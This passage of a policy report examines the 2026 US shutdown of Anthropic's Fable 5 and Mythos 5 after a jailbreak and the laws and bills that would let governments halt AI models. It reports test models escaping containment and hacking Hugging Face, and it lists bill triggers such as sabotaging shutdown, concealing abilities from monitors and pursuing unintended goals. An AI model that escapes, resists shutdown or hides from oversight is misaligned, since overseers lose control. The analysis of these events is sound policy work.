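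This suggests that the restart depended on real testing, though outsiders don't know what counted as a pass. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is unclear which technical standard they had failed. One of the two accounts may be incomplete, or the testers may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this one gap closed.

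### The letters of 26 and 30 June

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter. The annex listed more than 100, all American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Those organisations' foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's foreign employees, who had been unable to use the company's newest models for two weeks. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

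Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. As a response to a jailbreak of Fable 5, this order makes more sense if officials cared about who was using the model as well as what it could do, since they could name and vet the users of Mythos 5 but not the general public. Restoring Mythos 5 first also returned a defensive tool to the people who protect important systems.

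Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a letter in which Lutnick kept the right to change the list of users "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The other restrictions stayed in force until further notice. For the next four days, a cabinet secretary decided which organisations could use a private company's product. This is a very clear example of standing control over access, though it might have lasted only those four days.

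On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on for users worldwide the next day.

Access to Mythos 5 did not return to what it had been before the shutdown. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to other partners in the United States and abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence to do so. In early July, Axios reported that it was unclear when allied countries would get the models. The June order does not fully explain this, because the administration had already been approving lists of Mythos users in the spring.

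### The repair and the promises

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a classifier that detects the kind of request Amazon had used and passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more of the harmless requests made during everyday coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for this technique, while the extra refusals partly support the second.

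Everything else Anthropic agreed to was a continuing obligation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick listed three commitments in his letter of 30 June. Anthropic published four of its own the same day.

| What Anthropic did or promised | Where it appears | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Block the technique that Amazon reported | Anthropic's announcement | Done before the restart, with later adjustments |
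| Look for security risks and deal with them | Lutnick's letter | No end date |
| Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Lutnick's letter | No end date |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Lutnick's letter | No end date |
| Give officials early access to models and safeguards, so that they can test them before broad release | Anthropic's announcement | Each new model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security |
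| Tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share threat reports before publishing them | Anthropic's announcement | No end date |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | No end date |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry | Anthropic's announcement | Until there is one |

Only the first row addresses the fault that led to the order. The promises to look for risks and report jailbreaks are closely related, since they would help the government catch similar faults. The promises about future models go further because they give officials a part in later releases, though as published they do not let officials veto one. An administration official had been blunter on 13 June, telling Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration.

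In the 30 June letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's report for Reuters. The first condition does not depend on Anthropic's conduct, so the company could keep every commitment and still lose its models again. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

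Less of this was new than the table suggests. Anthropic described its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and had spent ten weeks helping officials develop the approach in the executive order, so giving officials early access expanded an existing practice. The consequences of falling short changed more. Before June, Anthropic would have risked an argument if it cut back its cooperation, but now Lutnick had put in writing that it might need a licence again.

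### How well the case fits the bargaining argument

The shutdown was costly to Anthropic, though nobody has published a figure. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and the older Claude models kept running, so the daily revenue loss may have been modest compared with that from losing an established product. The larger worry was probably the planned stock market listing. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that the risk of another government shutdown could stand in the way of that sale. The shutdown also caused problems for the government. Allies complained, security experts protested, and some European lawmakers cited the American "kill switch" as a reason to build their own AI. These pressures did not bring the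 models back within the first two weeks.

Anthropic also needed the consent of Lutnick, who signed the shutdown order and the two letters that relaxed it. In practice other agencies had to agree too, which makes the case more complicated than a bargain with a single official. Involving more agencies can lead to more demands, but it can also make it harder for any one official to extract a private favour.

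The best documented part of the argument is that there was no published test, followed closely by the reserved right to impose controls again. Outside review played no visible part in the restart. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". But the order's legal weakness does little to help a company that needs its product back within the month, and Anthropic got Fable 5 back by negotiating.

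The conditions for leverage were largely in place, but it is harder to show that they produced the concessions. If the argument is right, a developer will accept terms it would otherwise refuse, and the commitments on future models are the obvious candidates. However, Anthropic had been calling for a legal power to block unsafe models, provided that the process was fair and transparent, and a regulator with a clear rulebook might have asked for the same early access. It would help a great deal to know what officials had requested before 12 June and what Anthropic had turned down. The talks were private, and most of what is known about them comes from unnamed people defending one side.

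The dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, which was still in court, also makes it harder to isolate the shutdown's effect. A US official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood it had to be on the same side as the government to succeed. The official could have been describing the effect of the shutdown, or of months of accumulated trouble that the company wanted to end before selling shares. The government might have approached a developer it was on better terms with more quietly, or that developer might have fought harder.

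Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June executive order, although the order makes that path voluntary.

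## What laws and bills let a government order a shutdown

The tools Kessler had in mind come from export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Ted Lieu's office called the June order an awkward use of that law. Lieu has since proposed a bill written for shutdowns, and a senator has proposed another. In August the European Commission gained the power to take a model off the European market.

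An official's leverage under each of these laws and bills depends on what must happen before the official can act, who decides, how long an order lasts, what ends it and who can review it.

### The legal grounds for the June order

Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter of 12 June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), concerns new technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers under the Act.

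Section 4817(b)(1) lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence. But the U.S. Code applies this power to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process led by the President. That process must include a period for public comment, and participants must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would work, and how they would affect its development in the United States. Neither Mayer Brown nor the other legal commentary on the letter mentions any such identification for AI models. Kessler's testimony that the letter skipped interagency review doesn't help the government's case, but agencies could have identified the technology earlier.

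Section 744.22(b) is easier to use. It lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, or heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS can do this without public comment or joint identification first. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's models give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it says there is no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

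Commerce normally uses is-informed letters much more narrowly than it did with Anthropic, which lost all its customers when it received one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes letters that restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

The regulation also makes it hard to resume service. Section 744.22 requires officials to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a developer that asked to serve foreign users again would probably be refused. The section sets no expiry date for a licence requirement and no test for lifting one. Anthropic's realistic way out was to persuade Lutnick to change or withdraw his letter, which he eventually did.

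### Is using a model remotely an export?

When an engineer in Toronto types a question and a server in Virginia sends back an answer, the model's weights stay on the server. Lutnick's order makes sense only if Anthropic has still exported something to Canada.

Rozenshtein considered three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit the law best, but since they never leave Anthropic's servers, a control on them would mostly affect the company's own foreign employees. The model's answers might also count, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack tool could qualify. The third possibility is access to the running model, whatever the user asks of it. Rozenshtein called the overall legal framework "facially plausible", but that was on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg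 published the letter.

The letter turned out to name the models themselves. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this makes the theory about answers harder to rely on. Lutnick did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help someone build, and an answer does not exist until a user asks for it. Mayer Brown objects that Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology qualifies only if it is required for making or using something else that the rules cover, and the letter identifies no such thing.

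The remaining possible basis is access to the model, but Commerce's own guidance weighs against treating that access as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. For foreigners inside the United States, access counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights or code.

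Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Access to a model then gradually gives away some of what its weights contain. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The comparison favours Anthropic, but how strongly depends on how much of a model's ability distillation can recover, which no court has examined.

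Another limit may matter more than the commentary suggests. US sanctions law protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from trade controls, though it is unsettled whether an AI model's output qualifies. The Harvard Law Review essay says that sanctions law has this protection and the export regulations lack it. But ECRA's section 4817(b)(4) bars the Secretary from using that subsection to control technology described in the same protection. So if a court decided that model output qualifies, its decision could undermine Lutnick's first ground even though he relied on export law. The second ground would need a separate challenge.

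### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would remove part of the doubt by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the June order. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill targets Chinese companies that avoid the chip rules by renting computing power in data centres outside China.

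Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this authority. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes vote to settle a doubt rather than fill a known gap, and a bill passed by one chamber in 2026 cannot determine what a 2018 law means. The three advisory opinions are better evidence.

The Act would not fully legalise an order like the one in June. Commerce would still need to show that a model is an item the export rules cover. It would also have to determine that remote use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That risk test would be easy to meet for a model that can write cyberattacks, but it would still be a statutory requirement.

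The Senate had not passed the bill by late November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three other export bills in the annual defence package. One of them is the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, its updated version would permanently bar anyone in China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Congress may therefore legislate on remote chip rental while leaving the law on remote use of models as uncertain as it was in June.

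### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the June order came from one of Anthropic's customers. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It said that it had lost overnight the latest tool at the centre of its product, and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic said the same day that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

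Legion could not easily challenge the order in court. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section (2024) exempts export control from that Act's chapter on judicial review and from its rules on public consultation. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued the order exceeded ECRA. Legion also raised the point about informational materials.

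No judge decided these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, and that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. If he did, a challenger would have to start again with the same questions unanswered. Officials may never have to defend a stop in court if they keep each one to a few weeks.

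Commerce must report to eight congressional committees at least every 180 days on what it has done under section 4817. Two reports can be far enough apart for nine shutdowns as long as Fable 5's, so a shutdown could end before Congress received a report on it.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks, since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

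- steps to comply with the provider's duties under the Act;
- steps to reduce a risk, if a formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models;
- restricting the model on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The article requires a serious and substantiated concern for the second kind of measure. The third, which amounts to a shutdown in Europe, only has to meet the general condition of being necessary and appropriate. A court might well expect stronger evidence for a withdrawal than for a milder measure, but the article does not explicitly require it.

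If a provider does not comply with a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission usually cannot impose a measure immediately. It can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights that apply in EU product-safety law. The Commission must state its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though it can act first in urgent cases. The provider can challenge the measure in the EU's courts. Filing a case does not automatically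 suspend the measure, but a judge can suspend it.

The structured dialogue is openly a negotiation, in which a provider makes promises and the regulator agrees not to act. Unlike in Anthropic's talks with Lutnick, the promises have to concern a systemic risk. An official could still hint at an unrelated favour in a private meeting, but could not write it into the Commission's decision. Article 93 is weaker on restarts, because it sets no time limit on a withdrawal and no standard a withdrawn model must meet to return. A provider whose model was already off the market would therefore be in a position closer to Anthropic's.

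A withdrawal under Article 93 would cover only the EU market. Providers can block users by location much more easily than by nationality, so an EU order is less likely to take a model offline everywhere by accident.

In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because of its exemption for research. If they are right, the Commission could withdraw a model from customers but might have no power over the same model while its developer was still testing it.

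### The Hugging Face incident and the bill that followed it

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is now closely linked to an escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI was running a test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Reason that the system had by most accounts done what its testers directed it to do.

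Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Reason mentions concerns that it was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. That seems unfair, because the text before the U.S. House of Representatives has a drafting stamp of 13 July, more than a week before the disclosure. The incident gave the sponsors a striking example for a bill they had already written. The early drafting may also explain why the text fits the incident so poorly.

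The bill would cover a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The government could order a stop only after a "covered incident", which must occur outside structured testing. The bill might not apply to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), involved a model OpenAI had not released. Excluding the breach because it began in a test is debatable, since an agent that has broken into another company's servers is hardly still in a controlled environment. The model's unreleased status is a stronger reason to exclude it, because the bill covers technology that a company makes available to third parties.

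Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it fits that case no better. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing, and nobody has reported that it caused a death or serious damage. The revenue rule might also have excluded Fable 5. If "such technology" in the definition means the particular model, Fable 5 had no revenue from the previous year because it was only three days old. A regulator could read the phrase to include all of a developer's models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, but the plainest reading exempts new models at the point when officials know least about them.

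### What counts as a reason to stop a model

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

1. Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
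4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

This trigger is strict in one respect, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", and a well-founded fear of one is not enough. Supporters sometimes describe the bill differently. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by Lieu's office that it would let the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". His wording resembles the part of the bill about graduated measures that developers might have to be able to carry out, not the clause on emergency orders.

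In another respect the trigger is loose, because only the second kind of incident requires a minimum level of harm. An AI agent that hid a failed step from a monitoring program, or tidied up files nobody had asked it to touch, might count as the third or fourth kind. The definition of loss of control lists serious examples, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but is not limited to them. If minor misbehaviour of this kind is common, the Secretary could usually point to some incident, and the trigger would not lower the pressure on a developer.

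The order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which gives a court a standard for reviewing it. A government would struggle to justify shutting down a model used by millions because one of its outputs had misdescribed its actions.

### How an order would work and what would end it

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would decide whether to order a shutdown. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. A developer that received an order would have to preserve the system's weights and records of its activity, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on its reasons for the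 order. A developer that defied an order would risk a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day.

An order would have no expiry date or test for a restart. Suppose the Secretary stops a model on 1 March. The developer has until 3 March to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the developer files on the last day, the Secretary has until 8 March to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., until 30 April, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

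Now suppose the engineers fix the fault on 20 March. The period for reconsideration closed more than two weeks earlier, and the bill has no other procedure for presenting the repair and asking for the model back. A judge would mainly consider whether the Secretary was entitled to issue the order on 1 March, and a later repair may have little bearing on that. The developer has to hope that the Secretary lifts the order voluntarily. This sequence is likely, since Anthropic's repair in June took over two weeks.

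Even so, the bill would improve on export control in some ways. It gives the developer a right to go to a named court, and it requires a finding about a defined incident and a report to Congress on that finding. But it sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it. It also exempts non-public information submitted by developers from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might still not know why a model had disappeared.

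The bill would also add to the government's existing powers. It amends only the Homeland Security Act, so Commerce could keep sending is-informed letters. A developer would then have to satisfy two departments, and a promise from one would not bind the other.

### Users whom the Secretary flags

Developers would also need the technical means to suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the developer "or the Secretary" identifies as risky. The risk could be another covered incident or a violation of the law or the service's terms.

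Terms of service are long, and companies write them for their own purposes, so they may forbid sharing a password or using a model to develop a rival product. Under this clause, a cabinet secretary could identify a customer as likely to break one of those rules, and the developer would need a mechanism ready to cut that customer off.

The bill requires the developer to have the mechanism at all times, but it does not explicitly require the developer to use it whenever the Secretary names someone. The explicit power to order its use arises only after a covered incident, and any order must be proportionate to that incident. However, the Secretary's role in choosing users is part of the standing requirement, not the emergency power, and the department would write the detailed rules. A developer might act on the Secretary's list of names without waiting for a formal order, because the Secretary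 could shut down its model. This clause comes closer to standing control than anything else in the bill because it concerns who may use a model that is running normally.

### Senator Kennedy's alternative

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed leaving the government out of the decision to shut down a model. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would make the developer responsible for using it, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Kennedy worries that a model able to improve itself might escape human control.

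Kennedy's bill would guarantee a shutdown capability without creating a new shutdown authority, so officials would gain no new threat to bargain with. But the bill would do nothing about a developer that saw the danger and chose to keep earning money, or that honestly disagreed with the government about how dangerous its model was, as Anthropic did in June. Officials would then presumably use export control again. The bill would leave that law as uncertain as it is now, while the mandatory switch would make orders under it easier to obey.

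On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, did so. Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

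Paul's question about prescriptions is reasonable to ask of an open-ended mandate, but it is much less of a problem for Lieu's bill, which sets thresholds for computing power and revenue. The hospital that depends on a large general-purpose model is a harder case. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules on what developers must be able to do, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to an earlier version of the model. The bill's clause on emergency orders mentions neither.

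### The arguments over a government switch

Supporters' simplest argument is that nobody should have to rely on a developer's goodwill. The campaign group ControlAI adds, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, that an official with evidence of an emergency has no ready-made way to stop several companies at once. This concern is partly weakened by what happened in June, when Anthropic's models were offline within five hours of Lutnick's letter, even though the law behind it was a poor fit. But that case involved only one company, which had a known address and chose to comply. Officials could lose critical time if they had to stop four developers on the same night and one of them disputed what counts as an export.

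Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers with reliable controls will win customers their competitors can't, and compares those controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. That may be true of the technical means to stop a system, but it is less obviously true of a switch that a government official can order someone to use, since that may put off foreign customers.

Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported the kind of guaranteed shutdown capability in the bill. As the office describes it, the question was about developers keeping a working switch. The poll therefore supports Kennedy's bill as much as Lieu's, and it doesn't measure support for letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

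Critics have at least three complaints, the most technical of which is that a mandatory switch is a backdoor. O'Grady (2026) argues this in the CyberScoop article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*. The Clipper Chip was a US government design from the 1990s for encrypting phone calls, with a spare key for each chip that the authorities could obtain. Security researchers objected that a deliberate way in for the government is also a weakness that others can exploit. The comparison is strained, because Lieu's bill would not give the government a key. The developer would operate the switch, and the provider of a hosted model can already cut off every user. O'Grady's objection would be stronger if the department's rules required new remote controls inside the systems that businesses build on a model, because an attacker who took over such a control could switch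 off a hospital's or a power company's software. O'Grady would prefer mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability.

Thierer worries instead that developers would do only what the rule requires rather than compete on safety, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also doubts that officials could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack in progress. This doubt is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes, since the Secretary would first have to consult two other officials and determine that an incident had occurred. The concern about a false baseline is harder to assess. Minimum standards sometimes become targets, but the bill's minimum is a working off switch, and it is not clear what safety work a developer would give up because it had to maintain one.

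The complaint with the most support in the text is about vagueness. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Lieu's bill specifies who can order a shutdown, but the incident that justifies it could be almost trivial, and the order could cover anything from one account to the entire model.

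### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither American bill had become law. Lieu's was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. After that date, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Their position will be stronger in the new Congress because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, and Moran co-chairs a new bipartisan group of House members who work on AI safety. Lau and colleagues also mention Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders that wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of AI models with catastrophic risks.

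Kennedy's bill can still go through the Senate's ordinary procedure. Paul's objection shows only that one senator was opposed, so it is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote.

For a developer deciding whether to accept an official's terms, the columns on how an order ends matter more than the one on what triggers it. Lieu's bill would let the developer appeal to a court, and the EU gives it a hearing in most cases. But under both, as under export control, a developer that has repaired its model still needs the agreement of the authority that stopped it.

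| Instrument | What triggers a stop | Who decides | How long it lasts | What ends it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control (in force; use on AI models contested) | A finding of unacceptable risk that military intelligence in listed countries will use the item, or an interim control on an identified technology | Commerce Department | No limit | Commerce withdraws the requirement or grants a licence; under section 744.22 it presumes refusal | Courts, but without the usual law for challenging agencies; reports to Congress every 180 days under section 4817 |
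| EU AI Act, Article 93 (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No limit | No restart test; binding commitments can settle a case before a withdrawal | EU courts; the provider normally has a hearing first |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | No limit | The Secretary lifts the order or a court overturns it; no restart test | The Secretary, if asked within 48 hours; the D.C. appeals court, if asked within 60 days |
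| AI Emergency Button Act (fast-track request blocked) | The developer's own judgement | The developer | The developer chooses | The developer restarts the model | No government order to review |

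## Government approval of who gets new models

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before it releases a model. Yet by the summer of 2026, US officials had a say in which companies could use the newest models and when. This began about six weeks before the shutdown of Fable 5, so the shutdown cannot have caused it, though it may explain why developers later found it hard to refuse officials.

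### The refusal over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, in April and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The company then planned to admit about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An administration official said on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

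Officials cited security and computing capacity as reasons to keep the list short. Security is a plausible reason, but a company normally decides for itself whether it has enough computers to serve its customers.

Legally, this was a request, with no published order or stated penalty, but defying it could have restarted Anthropic's quarrel with the administration. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) explains that the company had only recently begun to repair relations after refusing the military unconditional use of its software.

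By June, officials had approved 111 organisations, almost as many as Anthropic had wanted in April. The refusal therefore seems to have done less to limit the number than to establish that officials would see the names. Anthropic did not always wait for their approval, as when it later added about 50 organisations.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House had spent more than a year trying to minimise AI regulation, but alarm about Mythos also pushed it towards reviewing models before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An early draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Companies had pushed for 14 days, TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reported, and Trump called off the first signing because he worried about competition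 from China. The final order allows up to 30 days.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA runs a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the partners, and it sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered.

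A developer that stayed out would break no law, because the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the official machinery it builds. The order also left agencies' existing powers intact, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic ten days later, even though the company had cooperated with officials before launching Fable 5.

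Government testing had mattered less until then. Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI, but thezvi noted in May that the results were only for information. Officials later told CAISI to stop that work while they implemented the order, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

On 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Lutnick discussed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American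 AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff in a memo, quoted by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was milder, describing the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sending officials a list is a much smaller concession than waiting for them to approve each customer. The memo is probably more accurate, since it matches what the White House offices had asked for. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

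Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The press accounts describe a request and mention no threat. But Lutnick had sent Anthropic its is-informed letter less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI could see what a refusal might bring. Mondaq's legal analysis *License To Model* (2026) describes the new approach as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of export controls.

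### Gold Eagle and the White House's denial

In mid-July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now choosing which companies could use new frontier models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said the government would in future have to explicitly approve the partners in such programmes. According to another account in the article, the decision belonged to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House had launched that week.

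A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The June order does not fully support either version. It set up the clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and gave it no authority over who uses a model. A separate clause invites developers to choose trusted partners with the government, which gives the government a larger role than officials acknowledged in their denial, though not a veto. CNBC relied on anonymous sources for a claim about future releases, so its report is weaker evidence than the GPT-5.6 case. Still, the denial is hard to reconcile with that case, in which Lutnick asked whether the government had approved a model. Officials may have meant only that they issue no formal approvals. A company that refused to submit its list would have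 defied an instruction for which nobody had named a legal basis, and would have faced the same risk of an export-control letter as OpenAI.

### The unpublished framework

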